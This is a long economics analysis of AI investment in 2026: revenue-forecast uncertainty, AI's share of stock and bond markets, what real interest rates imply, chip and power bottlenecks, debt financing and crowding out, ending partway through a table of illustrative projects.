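The price of computing is known fairly well, which leaves five uncertain links. Suppose that each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two, in the sense that there is about a two-thirds chance that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the uncertainty in the product is:

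2^√5 = 4.7

The factor is smaller than 2⁵, or 32, because some estimates will probably be too high and others too low. Even so, if the median forecast of AI's income is $3 trillion a year, the two-thirds range runs from $0.6 trillion to $14 trillion.

The average forecast is much higher than the median, because errors that multiply are lopsided. Halving $100 takes away $50, but doubling it adds $100, so the average of the two results is $125. With five such links:

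average ÷ median = e^(s² ÷ 2), where s = √5 × ln 2 = 1.55

The average is 3.3 times the median, so a median of $3 trillion implies an average of about $10 trillion. We can convert both into investment by assuming, as Wachter and Wachter do, that capital receives a third of AI income and must earn 40% of its value each year.

| Forecast used | AI income per year | Capital stock it supports | Yearly replacement |
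|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $3 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $0.6 trillion |
| Average | $10 trillion | $8.3 trillion | $2.1 trillion |

The five largest spenders are investing about $0.8 trillion in 2026, which is more than the median forecast supports and less than half of what the average supports. Two people with identical beliefs about AI could therefore disagree about whether investment is too high because one plans for the median and the other for the average. An investor who wants the highest expected profit should use the average, even though there is a 78% chance that AI will earn less than the average.

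The average is somewhat suspect because it depends heavily on unlikely outcomes. In this example, about 60% of the average comes from the top tenth of outcomes, in which AI earns more than $22 trillion a year. If we cap AI's earnings at the $62 trillion that the world's workers are paid, the average falls from $10 trillion to $8 trillion.

The assumed uncertainty matters even more. If each link could be wrong by a factor of three instead of two, the average would be 20 times the median, or $61 trillion a year. Knowing less about AI would then seem to justify building far more data centres, which is absurd unless there are independent reasons to think the extreme outcomes are plausible. Anyone who uses an average forecast to argue for more investment should be able to describe the outcomes that raise the average and defend the probabilities assigned to them.

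The errors may not be independent. If AI proves more capable than expected, it will probably also automate more tasks and earn more revenue. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of errors, the combined uncertainty rises from a factor of 4.7 to about 15. Other errors offset each other. An unexpectedly good algorithm makes AI more useful, but if rivals can copy it, prices fall and the algorithm's inventor keeps less of the gain.

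## What do financial markets imply, and how much of a portfolio could AI command?

Investors can't forecast AI's returns precisely either, but they still have to decide what to pay for AI companies. *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) reports that on 11 October 2026, 41 AI-related companies made up 48.7% of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. On Bianco's figures, that share is higher than in any earlier boom except the railways, though he used a broader list of AI companies than the chart he was updating.

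The list comes from Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan and includes 29 companies directly involved in AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. Other definitions give different shares of the S&P 500. Goldman Sachs put the share at about 45% in April, up from about 25% when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, according to investingLive's *AI stocks near 45% of S&P 500 weight, Goldman flags rising concentration* (2026). The information technology sector was 39% of the index in June, according to Benzinga's *Tech's Grip On S&P 500 Hits Record 39%* (2026), but that sector leaves out Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Hoffman (2026), in *The $42 Trillion AI Economy*, counted 218 companies with some link to AI, including industrial suppliers, and put their share at 62% in July.

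All these figures include each company's whole value, so Amazon's shops and warehouses count as AI. They show how much money is in companies that AI could help or hurt, not how much of those companies' value depends on AI.

I would expect the share of a world index to be lower.

American companies make up roughly 60% of the value of the main world indexes, so if 49% of that American share is AI-related, American AI companies are about 29% of the total. Including Asian chipmakers would bring the figure closer to a third. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported in June that technology's weight in world shares was still rising, most sharply in emerging markets.

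Lenders are also exposed to AI. It accounted for a record 15.4% of American investment-grade corporate debt in April, according to a newsletter quoted in Suresh's *AI Trade Risk* (2026). *32万亿美元市值背后* (凤凰网, 2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg analysis, reports that technology companies accounted for a record 19.7% of new high-yield bonds, the riskier kind, mainly because of data centres. Across more than 70 pension funds, the same analysis found about 44% of share investments in technology.

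Some of the most important AI companies listed only recently or are still private. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading in November, well above the $1.4–1.5 trillion that investors had suggested in late October. Bianco's October figure doesn't include Anthropic. OpenAI has no public market price yet, but it has filed confidentially for a listing that could come in 2027.

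### The fall in autumn 2026

Before the market as a whole fell, AI shares struggled while other shares rose. On 21 October the S&P 500 was setting records while its median company was still about 15% below its own peak, according to EconoTimes' *The S&P 500's Median Stock Stays 15% Below Its Peak* (2026).

On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. The next day, trading in Seoul halted automatically, and Tokyo and Taipei entered bear markets. 凤凰网 blamed the American midterm elections, because the victorious Democrats might slow data-centre construction. Reuters also reported worries about financing and the returns on AI spending.

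Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. *Rallye im S&P 500* (2026) reports that by early December the wider market had recovered strongly but many AI infrastructure shares had not. On 4 December the Nasdaq 100 fell another 2.6%, and the S&P 500 fell 1.5%.

These falls are little guide to AI's potential. Limits on construction would hurt companies that sell chips, but could raise the rents that existing data centres earn. The falls show how quickly AI's share of a portfolio can change without any drop in construction. If Bianco's 41 companies lost 15% and the others held their value, AI's weight would fall from 49% to about 45%.

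### What interest rates should do

Share prices are a poor guide to whether investors expect transformative AI, because fast growth might raise them while extinction would make them worthless. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, look instead at real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to die. Either belief reduces saving, so borrowers must offer more to attract it:

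real interest rate = ρ + η × g

Here g is the growth of consumption per person, and ρ is impatience plus any yearly risk of death. The parameter η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, as it does for the planner in *GATE*. With η at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI that goes well, gives a real rate of 31%. A 2% yearly risk of extinction would add about two percentage points to the real rate.

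They tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and forecasts for 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher real rates, and higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth. But all these countries grew at ordinary speeds, so the data can't confirm what would happen at 30% growth.

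Chow and two colleagues first proposed the test in January 2023, when long-term real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates have since risen. The ten-year real yield on US government bonds was 2.95% in early December 2026 (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). The 30-year real yield was about the same in late September, a level that Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, calls a generational rarity.

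AI may explain part of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September. *Is It Real?* (Chinn 2026) shows that most of the rise was in real rates, not expected inflation. A Reuters columnist suggests that bond markets may be adjusting to larger AI spending plans, which increase the demand for savings. PIMCO attributes most of the rise to changed expectations about Federal Reserve policy.

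In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin said in March that a 30-year real interest rate of 2.75% was high by recent standards but far below what people who believe transformative AI is imminent should expect. He thought even a forecast of 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

A substantial chance of much faster growth can be hard to detect as well. Suppose consumption grows by 1% a year for 20 years, then either continues at that pace or grows by 30% a year for ten years. With the settings above, the 30-year real rate would be:

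| Chance of the boom | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 25% | 2.9% |
| 50% | 4.1% |
| Certain | 11.7% |

The rate barely moves at first because a bond's price is an average over possible futures. In the boom, people are about twenty times richer and hardly need the bond's payment, so that future adds little to the price. The actual rate of about 2.95% would fit a 25% chance of a boom in this example, but it would fit ordinary growth of 2% with no boom equally well. A 10% or 25% chance of such a boom could still justify far more AI investment, because data centres, unlike bonds, might pay much more if it came.

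The equation also has exceptions. If growth becomes more uncertain, people save more as a precaution, which lowers the rate by ½ × η² × the variance of growth. With η at 2 and a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the rate falls by two percentage points. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth comes in different kinds. Chow and colleagues accept that if AI creates new goods that people badly want, an extra dollar could stay valuable even to the rich, so rates need not rise.

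### What happens when a new model comes out

Many things besides AI affect the level of interest rates, so *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines how rates changed around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began before the release, perhaps because outside experts already had access to some models.

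To separate good news from bad, Andrews and Farboodi checked whether forecasters on Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that brought the date earlier and did not change significantly around the other 13.

If release dates were random within each year, movements as large as those from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after would occur about 4% of the time. The figure is 13% for the 30-day window, so the evidence that yields stayed lower is weaker. Removing any one date made little difference, but removing certain sets of two or three dates made the result around good news statistically insignificant.

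Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No", based on an early version of the study. In the simplest model, falling yields mean investors expect slower growth or think an extreme outcome is less likely. But the implied changes are implausibly large. Each release would have cut expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or about 1.5 points across all 30 releases. Andrews and Farboodi themselves conclude that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because good news about AI moves the price of bonds that have no direct connection to it.

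There are at least three ways to reconcile falling yields with faster expected growth:

- **Unequal gains.** In a model by Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The people who set bond prices may not be the ones who gain.
- **More saving by the rich.** If AI mainly enriches people who save much of what they receive, their savings push rates down.
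- **Safer government debt.** Faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of yearly productivity growth would make US government debt worth $1.3 trillion more.

Andrews and Farboodi found little sustained change in the price of insurance against an American default, which is some evidence against the last explanation. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields rose around releases of open-weight models, and this complicates all three explanations. None of these studies shows how much AI investment would be profitable.

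### From profits to a portfolio share

A different approach is to estimate what AI companies might eventually be worth:

portfolio share = yearly profit × valuation multiple ÷ world financial wealth

If AI earns a fifth of gross world product, as Masayoshi Son forecasts, and a third of that income goes to capital, profit after replacing worn-out equipment would be about $3.1 trillion a year. If 60% goes to capital, it would be $5.6 trillion.

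The multiple is roughly 1 ÷ (required return − expected growth of profits). At a required return of 15%, it is about 7 if investors expect no profit growth and 20 if they expect profits to grow by 10% a year indefinitely. The table uses a round figure of $350 trillion for the value of the world's shares, bonds, bank deposits and other financial assets.

| Yearly AI profit | Multiple of 7 | Multiple of 20 | Multiple of 30 |
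|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 2% | 6% | 9% |
| $3 trillion | 6% | 17% | 26% |
| $6 trillion | 12% | 34% | 51% |

For comparison, Hoffman's figures imply that the S&P 500 was worth about $68 trillion in July. Bianco's 41 companies would then be worth about $33 trillion, or 9% of the assumed total, though much of that value comes from older businesses such as advertising.

Under these estimates, AI's share of wealth could therefore shrink, or it could grow several times over. The multiple matters as much as the profit, and the multiple depends on growth that nobody can observe. If an AI boom also made land and other companies more valuable, total wealth would rise and AI's share would be smaller than in the table.

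### How much should one investor hold?

The standard portfolio rule starts from the investor instead of the industry. Putting a larger share of savings into AI raises the expected gain in proportion, but raises the cost of the risk with the square of the share. The best balance is:

share = expected excess return ÷ (risk aversion × variance)

The excess return is what AI shares earn above a safe investment. Variance is volatility squared, where volatility measures how widely yearly returns vary. With an excess return of 5%, volatility of 35% and risk aversion of 3, the share is:

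0.05 ÷ (3 × 0.35²) = 14%

Risk aversion of 3 means that doubling someone's wealth makes an extra dollar worth an eighth as much to them. The next table keeps risk aversion at 3.

| Expected excess return | Volatility of 25% | Volatility of 35% | Volatility of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 5% | 3% |
| 5% | 27% | 14% | 7% |
| 8% | 43% | 22% | 11% |

At the original return and volatility, a bolder investor with risk aversion of 2 would hold 20%, and a more cautious one with risk aversion of 5 would hold 8%. The expected return is the hardest number to estimate. With volatility of 35%, even 25 years of data would leave an error of about seven percentage points either way, which is larger than the 5% return.

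The rule can also be used in reverse, to find the excess return that would justify a given portfolio. Someone whose savings are all in an S&P 500 fund has 49% in AI-related companies. At 35% volatility, that would be the best choice only if those companies earned an excess return of 18% a year. At 25% volatility, which may be more realistic for large companies with many businesses, the required excess return is 9%. This is only a rough check, because it treats everything outside AI as safe.

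The rule also doesn't determine how much all investors together will hold in AI shares, because somebody has to own every share that exists. If investors want more AI shares than there are, prices rise and expected returns fall until they no longer want more.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule ignores wages, which are most people's largest source of income. Suppose someone has $200,000 in savings and future pay worth $1 million today. In a boom, AI cuts the value of that pay by 20%, or $200,000, and AI shares triple. Holding $100,000 of AI shares would make up the loss, but the rule's 14% of savings is only $28,000. People whose pay would rise with AI, such as chip designers, have reason to hold less. Many workers who most need this insurance have too little saved to buy it.

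If enough people buy AI shares as insurance against AI, they will accept a low return on them. Andrews and Farboodi cite Andrew Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), which includes hedging among the reasons AI progress might raise share prices. High prices would then partly reflect fear of AI rather than an expectation of large profits. They could still encourage investment, since companies could raise money more cheaply.

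*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) describes a related reason to save. In the model, AI eventually takes over all work, and each household receives AI labour in proportion to the capital it owns at that moment. A household that is 10% richer gets 10% more AI labour. Households therefore save more to get ahead of each other, but their relative positions don't change because they all do it.

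Surprisingly, the extra saving comes with higher interest rates. Capital brings a claim on future AI labour and bonds don't, so bonds must pay more to attract savers. One-year rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the contest. Actual rates are far lower. The two-year Treasury yield was 4.86% in early December, before subtracting inflation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). In Maresca's later model, rates fall to nearly zero, so the prediction depends heavily on who receives the gains and who buys the bonds.

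Other possibilities are reasons to invest less in AI. Governments might tax AI profits heavily, or AI might bring a catastrophe or an abundance in which property no longer matters. If owners could keep and use their gains in only half of the cases in which AI succeeds, the expected payoff from success would halve.

Ordinary investors may also be unable to buy shares in the companies that gain most. Anthropic was worth more than a trillion dollars before the public could buy its shares, so early private investors received most of the increase up to then. A fund that holds only listed companies can invest heavily in AI and still miss the largest gains.

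### Why market prices are weak evidence about investment

A company's share price reflects the value of everything it owns, but its decision to invest depends on the return it expects from the next data centre. A company with $1 trillion of equipment might be worth $3 trillion because it has loyal customers and few rivals, but it could still lose money on another $100 billion of equipment.

Buying shares doesn't usually pay for equipment either. SpaceX raised a record $86.2 billion when it listed at a value of $1.8 trillion, so the new money was less than 5% of that value. When investors later trade those shares, SpaceX receives nothing.

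*Financing the AI boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, warns that the share prices of AI firms have run far ahead of what debt markets imply. Both markets could be right, because a lender receives at most the promised payments, while a shareholder's potential gain has no limit. If a company has a one in ten chance of an enormous profit, its high share price could be justified even though lenders are right to worry about being repaid.

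Finally, share prices leave out anything that investors don't expect to receive. If customers keep most of AI's benefit, share prices won't include that part, and they also won't include harm to people who have no claim on the companies. So markets could value every AI company correctly even if the world were investing far too little in AI, or far too much.

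## How fast could more capital be put to use?

Even if the world is investing too little in AI, it couldn't correct this quickly. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimates that the world will add about 30 gigawatts of AI computing in 2026. At Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt, that costs $1.2 trillion. If investors offered twice as much but suppliers could raise output by only 10% within the year, the price would climb to about $75 billion per gigawatt, and the extra $1.2 trillion would buy only three more gigawatts.

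Economists call this extra expense an adjustment cost. Suppliers receive the money as profit and can use it to build factories, so it isn't all wasted. But an investor who pays $75 billion for a data centre needs almost twice the income to break even, and will have to compete with cheaper data centres once those factories open. The most profitable level of investment this year can therefore be far below what it would be if suppliers had five years to prepare.

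### From lithography machines to local opposition

The longest delays are at the start of the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon wafers. Kandek (2026), in notes on an interview with Patel, reports that one gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips requires about 55,000 of the most advanced wafers, which would occupy roughly 3.5 of these machines for a year. The roughly 300 machines in use in March 2026 could supply about 86 gigawatts a year if they were used only for AI chips.

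Patel expects the world to add 50 gigawatts in 2027, 70 in 2028 and 90–100 in 2029. Adding that much in 2029 would occupy about 330 machines, more than existed in March. AI has grown faster than the chip industry so far partly by taking capacity from phones, a source of growth that will run out. Kandek says phones are getting more expensive or, at the cheaper end, not being made.

In July, ASML planned to make about 30% more EUV machines in each of the next two years without building new cleanrooms (Hsiao, *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint*, 2026). By October, it expected even this increase to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, and some customers wanted to order for 2029 and 2030 (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026).

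Memory is also scarce. A gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 170,000 wafers of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. According to the upcurious blog post *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, AI chips use stacked DRAM, which takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. The post put AI's share of the world's DRAM wafers at 20% in 2026 and reported that contract prices had risen 40–70%. If 30 gigawatts take a fifth of the wafers, 100 gigawatts would take two thirds of today's supply. One new factory will not produce wafers until the second half of 2028.

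In *Tracking Trillions*, Goldman Sachs's Lee and Greenbaum (2026) expect new capacity to bring memory prices back down, as it has after earlier shortages. They think similar price spikes will hit other components, such as optical links and chip packaging, because buyers rush to secure supply before it runs out.

Experts disagree about how much electricity limits investment. Van Nieuwerburgh called it the binding constraint in many places, since a grid connection and permits can take several years. Patel argued in March that expanding the US power supply would not be a problem. Both could be right, because power is slow to get but cheap relative to chips. Lee and Greenbaum assume that new generation costs $2.5 billion per gigawatt, so even paying double would add only about 6% to the cost of a $41 billion, one-gigawatt data centre. Leaving $28 billion of chips idle for a year would cost about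 $10 billion in depreciation and required return. Companies therefore have good reason to build their own generators, although turbines are also scarce, and Patel says that people buy them just to resell them.

Queues for grid connections exaggerate the shortage. Requests in Texas exceed five times the state's existing electricity supply, but some applicants are considering several sites for one project, according to EconoTimes' *An Estimate Puts U.S. Data-Center Buildout at 35% of Announced Capacity*. Orders for chips and lithography machines may also include duplicates, so a long order book is weaker evidence of lasting demand than it appears.

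Shortages of specialized labour, transformers and switchgear also delay construction. Lee and Greenbaum report that a data centre's building, cooling and electrical systems used to cost about $10 million per megawatt and now often cost $15–20 million. Part of the increase pays for better cooling and denser wiring, so scarcity doesn't explain all of it. Developers are also finding that some data centres they designed less than two years ago can't supply enough power and cooling for the next generation of chips.

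Local opposition could be the hardest limit to overcome with money. In August 2026 Patel said that New York was banning data centres and that Ohio was trying to make them pay the property tax of everyone within a certain radius. He expects such rules to reduce supply and raise costs. EconoTimes reported in November that the governor-elect of Texas also wants to pause new construction. Developers can move to places with less opposition, but they often have to wait longer for power there. If a data centre raises its neighbours' electricity bills or pollutes their air, a benevolent planner would take that harm into account and a company might not, so some of these restrictions may move investment closer to the social optimum.

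### A $6 billion factory and a trillion dollars of revenue

In August 2026, Dwarkesh asked Patel why suppliers don't expand much faster. Dwarkesh had used a language model to analyze SemiAnalysis's data on factory equipment, and it estimated that the tools to make one gigawatt of chips a year cost $3–4 billion. He put the total at $6 billion, including cleanrooms and buildings.

He then assumed that each gigawatt earns $100 billion a year. A factory that opens now will have supplied one gigawatt for five years by the end of the fifth year, a second for four years, and so on:

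5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 gigawatt-years

At $100 billion each, that is $1.5 trillion of revenue from a $6 billion factory. Dwarkesh subtracted half for other costs and still found that the remainder was more than a hundred times the cost of the factory. If the last dollar invested in factories earns anything close to this, the world is building far too few chip factories.

The $100 billion is generous, since Patel's highest figures for Anthropic are about $50–60 billion and the company's accounts imply an average of $17–26 billion. More importantly, earning that revenue requires not only the factory but also the five gigawatts of data centres, which cost another $205 billion, and the models that run in them, which cost money to develop.

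A fairer test is the surplus a data centre earns after its user cost and running costs, which together come to about $15 billion a year per gigawatt at a required return of 15%. Patel says that SpaceX has rented out capacity for $25–40 billion a year per gigawatt, but he expects most capacity to rent for less than $20 billion even at the end of 2027. At $20 billion, a gigawatt of chips that lasts five years earns a surplus of about $25 billion. The factory would still be an excellent investment, because it makes another gigawatt of chips every year. At $15 billion, there is no surplus and no reason to build the factory. The argument therefore depends on rents staying high until the factory opens, not on what Anthropic earns today.

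Suppliers expand slowly partly because they receive little of the surplus. Patel suggests that anyone who could persuade ASML to sell them an EUV machine for $400 million should buy it, wait, and resell it for more than $1 billion. If he's right, ASML charges less than half of what its machines are worth to buyers. Its own suppliers have even less reason to expand quickly. Carl Zeiss, the German company that makes the machines' mirrors, only recently accepted that it would need to equip 100 machines a year by 2030.

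Suppliers also bear most of the risk of a crash. A cloud company can stop ordering chips within a year or two, while a mirror factory may be usable for decades more. Customers could share this risk by paying in advance, and Dwarkesh asked why AI developers don't do this by giving Zeiss $10 billion. Patel replied that the developers don't yet have the cash, and that they would have to do the same for every company in the supply chain because more mirrors are useless without more memory.

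His second point is weaker than the first. Factories for an extra 30 gigawatts a year would cost about $180 billion on Dwarkesh's figure, less than a tenth of the $2 trillion that Patel expects the industry to invest in 2027. Suppliers are held back mainly by poor coordination and doubts about future demand, and those doubts are easing. In August, Patel still expected about 100 EUV machines in 2030. In September, JPMorgan analysts reported that ASML was looking for ways to make more than 110 in 2028, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*. So private companies probably are investing too little at the start of the supply chain, but suppliers have begun to correct this. That doesn't mean investors should spend more on data centres now, because the money would mostly bid up the price of existing chips.

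### What the build-out might cost

Projections of total spending over the next several years run to around $10 trillion.

| Projection | Area | Years | Total | Yearly average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Greenbaum, May 2026 | World | 2026–2031 | $7.6 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| Patel, August 2026 | World | 2024–2029 | $11 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September 2026 | United States | 2025–2032 | $10.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

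Patel's total is consistent with his forecast of capacity. The roughly 245 gigawatts he expects from 2026 to 2029 would cost about $10 trillion at $41 billion per gigawatt. The five largest American spenders invested another $0.6 trillion in 2024 and 2025.

Lee and Greenbaum built their baseline from Wall Street's March forecasts of Nvidia's sales, and they present it as a reference point for testing assumptions, not as a forecast. The baseline doesn't reach $1.6 trillion a year until 2031, but TrendForce now expects nine companies to spend nearly that much in 2027.

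Van Nieuwerburgh starts from a list of planned American data centres with a combined capacity of 527 gigawatts. In his central case, companies bring 182.8 gigawatts (35%) into operation by 2032 and another 117.2 later, and never complete the other 226.9. The data centres running by 2032 would use about as much electricity as all American homes do today. Completing the abandoned projects would cost another $9 trillion at current prices, so the assumed failure rate matters as much as any other number in the projection.

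Economic growth matters less. If real growth reached 4% a year, the average cost would fall from 3.63% of GDP to about 3%, according to an interview with Van Nieuwerburgh reported in 许's *史上最大投资潮*.

Lee and Greenbaum identify four assumptions that change such totals most:

- **How long chips last.** Van Nieuwerburgh's 182.8 gigawatts would contain about $5.1 trillion of computing equipment. Replacing it every four years would cost $1.3 trillion a year, compared with $0.85 trillion if it lasts six.
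- **What the buildings cost.** Lee and Greenbaum test a range of $11–19 million per megawatt. Across 182.8 gigawatts, the difference is almost $1.5 trillion.
- **Which chips companies buy.** Nvidia keeps about 75% of its data-centre chip revenue as gross margin, so custom chips can be much cheaper. They reduce total spending only if companies don't respond by buying more computing.
- **How long bottlenecks last.** Delays normally postpone spending without reducing it. But if many projects stall together, investors may start to doubt that the revenue will come, and cancel later projects.

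Under the fourth assumption, the physical limits are also a financial risk, because the owner of a data centre that opens two years late has to pay lenders during the delay.

### From cash to debt

Until late 2025, the largest AI companies paid for nearly all their investment out of profits, which protected the build-out from conditions in credit markets, according to the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics (2026). Investment is now too large for profits to cover nearly all of it. Patel expects companies to pay for $6 trillion of the $11 trillion with their own cash and borrow the other $5 trillion.

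According to *Financing the AI boom*, companies may prefer debt to issuing shares because AI share prices swing widely, new shares can be sold only when market conditions are favorable, and selling them dilutes existing owners. Private credit, meaning loans that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers, has grown especially fast. Such loans to AI-related companies rose from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly 8% of all private credit.

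The same study estimated in January that these loans might reach $300–600 billion by 2030. That range is probably too low, because the study assumed that yearly American data-centre spending would rise by $100–225 billion over five years. The worldwide capex of the five largest spenders is rising by about $400 billion in 2026 alone.

Meta's Hyperion data centre shows how companies can use debt that they don't report as their own. Meta sold 80% of the project, and a separate company created for the project borrowed $27 billion against assets worth about $30 billion. Meta doesn't report this debt as its own because it holds only a minority stake. It rents the site on a series of four-year leases, and must either renew them or make up part of any loss in the site's value. The lenders rely on that promise and on Meta's strong credit rating.

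With debt at 90% of the assets, a 10% fall in value would wipe out the owners' stake. The project's expected income is about 1.15 times its debt payments, so a drop of more than about 13% would leave it unable to pay them in full. Van Nieuwerburgh says that similar structures have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt and that banks hold roughly half of it. He thinks it's too early to call this a threat to the financial system, but worries that nobody can see who would bear the losses.

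It is uncertain whether lenders can supply $5 trillion. The investor Tunguz calculated that $4 trillion of new AI debt would enlarge the American corporate bond market by 34%, which implies that $5 trillion would enlarge it by more than 40%. Lenders would have to supply almost half the money, but the case for investing more because of a small chance of a huge payoff appeals only to shareholders.

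### What would 5%, 10% or 24% of world output displace?

Cash and credit both come from the world's saving, the part of income that people, companies and governments don't consume. *GATE* puts it at 27% of output, or about $34 trillion a year based on the IMF's projection for 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh's build-out would take less than 4% of that. Patel's additions for 2029 would cost about $3.9 trillion, roughly a tenth of world saving by then. Much of this saving already goes toward replacing worn-out houses, roads and machines, so AI would take a larger share of what is left for new investment.

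The next table shows what would happen if AI investment suddenly rose from about 0.7% of world output to several higher levels, including the 24% that *GATE* recommended for 2025. In the third column, total saving stays the same, so AI investment replaces other investment. In the fourth, people consume less to protect other investment. The last column shows how many EUV machines would be needed to make the chips if the money were spent on data centres at today's prices.

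| AI investment, share of output | Yearly sum | Cut in all other investment | Or cut in consumption | EUV machines needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6.3 trillion | 16% | 6% | 540 |
| 10% | $12.6 trillion | 35% | 13% | 1,080 |
| 24% | $30 trillion | 89% | 32% | 2,600 |

Investing 5% of world output in AI looks affordable, since countries have redirected larger shares of their output before. *Financing the AI boom* reports that American AI investment was about 1% of GDP in 2025, and that Japan's commercial property boom and Australia's mining boom were each more than five times as large relative to GDP. But those countries could draw on savings from abroad, which the world as a whole cannot do. Investing 24% would leave almost nothing for building and repairing everything else, including the power stations that data centres need.

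The table assumes that output stays the same. If AI made the economy grow quickly, saving would grow too, and a large share for AI would displace less other investment. But the investment has to come before most of that growth. The last column shows that factories are a tighter limit than savings for now. Even the 5% case needs almost twice as many EUV machines as were in use in March, so the world couldn't spend that much on data centres without driving prices far above today's.

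AI investment may already be displacing some other investment. An economist quoted by Fortune (2025) warned that data-centre construction could come at the expense of homebuilding, because both need builders and materials. West (2026) testified to the US Senate that other businesses were scaling back their investment plans. It is hard to know how much of this is due to AI, since high mortgage rates were holding back homebuilding anyway.

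### How interest rates choose who goes without

A data centre can displace a housing estate without anyone directly deciding that it should. If companies want to borrow more than savers want to lend, interest rates rise until some borrowers, such as the estate's developer, give up. Economists call this crowding out.

Patel says Meta recently borrowed at 5–6% and would happily pay 8%, because it expects a much higher return on computing. He offers this as a guess. He also thinks Anthropic would pay 20% to build its own capacity rather than rent at SpaceX's prices. By the usual formula, a 20% rate would bring the yearly capital cost of a $41 billion data centre to about $16 billion, still far less than a rent of $40 billion.

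A rise in rates hurts long-lived assets most. The table shows what different assets must earn each year, as a percentage of their price, if the required return rises from 5.5% to 8%. The depreciation rates are illustrative.

| Asset | Yearly depreciation | User cost at 5.5% | User cost at 8% | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 2% | 7.5% | 10% | 33% |
| Power station | 3% | 8.5% | 11% | 29% |
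| AI chips | 20% | 25.5% | 28% | 10% |

AI chips lose value so quickly that interest is a small part of their cost. Higher interest rates would therefore discourage investment in housing and power stations well before they discouraged investment in chips. This is efficient if chips earn more than houses do, but very costly if AI investors are mistaken, because the world would have given up homes without getting the expected returns.

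Governments can't easily give up borrowing, because they have to refinance old debt as it falls due:

extra interest ÷ tax revenue = (debt ÷ tax revenue) × share refinanced × rise in rates

Dwarkesh estimates that the US government spends 20% of its tax revenue on interest, and that a rise of one percentage point in interest rates would bring this to 25% over five years. This implies debt of about five times yearly revenue. A five-point rise would bring the share to about 45%, and continued borrowing of $2 trillion a year would push it above 60%. He expects the United States to cope by taxing data centres. However, corporate income tax supplies less than a tenth of federal revenue, and most of the rest comes from taxes on pay and personal income, which automation might shrink.

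Countries with few data centres to tax would have no such remedy. Dwarkesh names Pakistan and Nigeria, which have large debts relative to their revenue and must refinance them often. As a precedent, he cites the economist Basil Halperin's example of the early 1980s, when the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply to stop inflation and some 40 countries, mostly in Latin America, defaulted within the decade. An AI boom could thus harm poor countries before it brings them any benefit, and data-centre investors do not have to take that harm into account.

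A crisis on this scale seems unlikely before 2030, given the size of Patel's own forecast. Borrowing $5 trillion over six years averages about $0.8 trillion a year, less than half of what the US government borrows. Even if most of the borrowing came in the last two years, it would be a small part of world saving. A five-point rise would probably require much larger AI investment, or growth fast enough to make people save less.

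Higher rates would also reduce AI companies' sales by hurting their customers. A steady business that pays its owners $5 a year forever is worth $91 at a required return of 5.5% and $62.50 at 8%. Banks would suffer too if they had to pay more for funds while their existing loans still earned the old rates. Patel expects such companies to have less money for AI, so borrowing to build data centres could reduce demand for them.

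## Could investors be spending too little or too much?

Investors could be missing profitable AI projects even if society would be better off with less AI investment. They could also be losing money on projects that leave everyone else richer. The table shows four possible projects, each costing $10 billion.

| Project | Investors receive | Other people gain or lose | Investors' profit | Net gain to everyone |
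|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable and useful | $15 billion | +$5 billion | +$5 billion | +$10 billion |
| Useful but unprofitable | $8 billion | +$12 billion | −$2 billion | +$10 billion |
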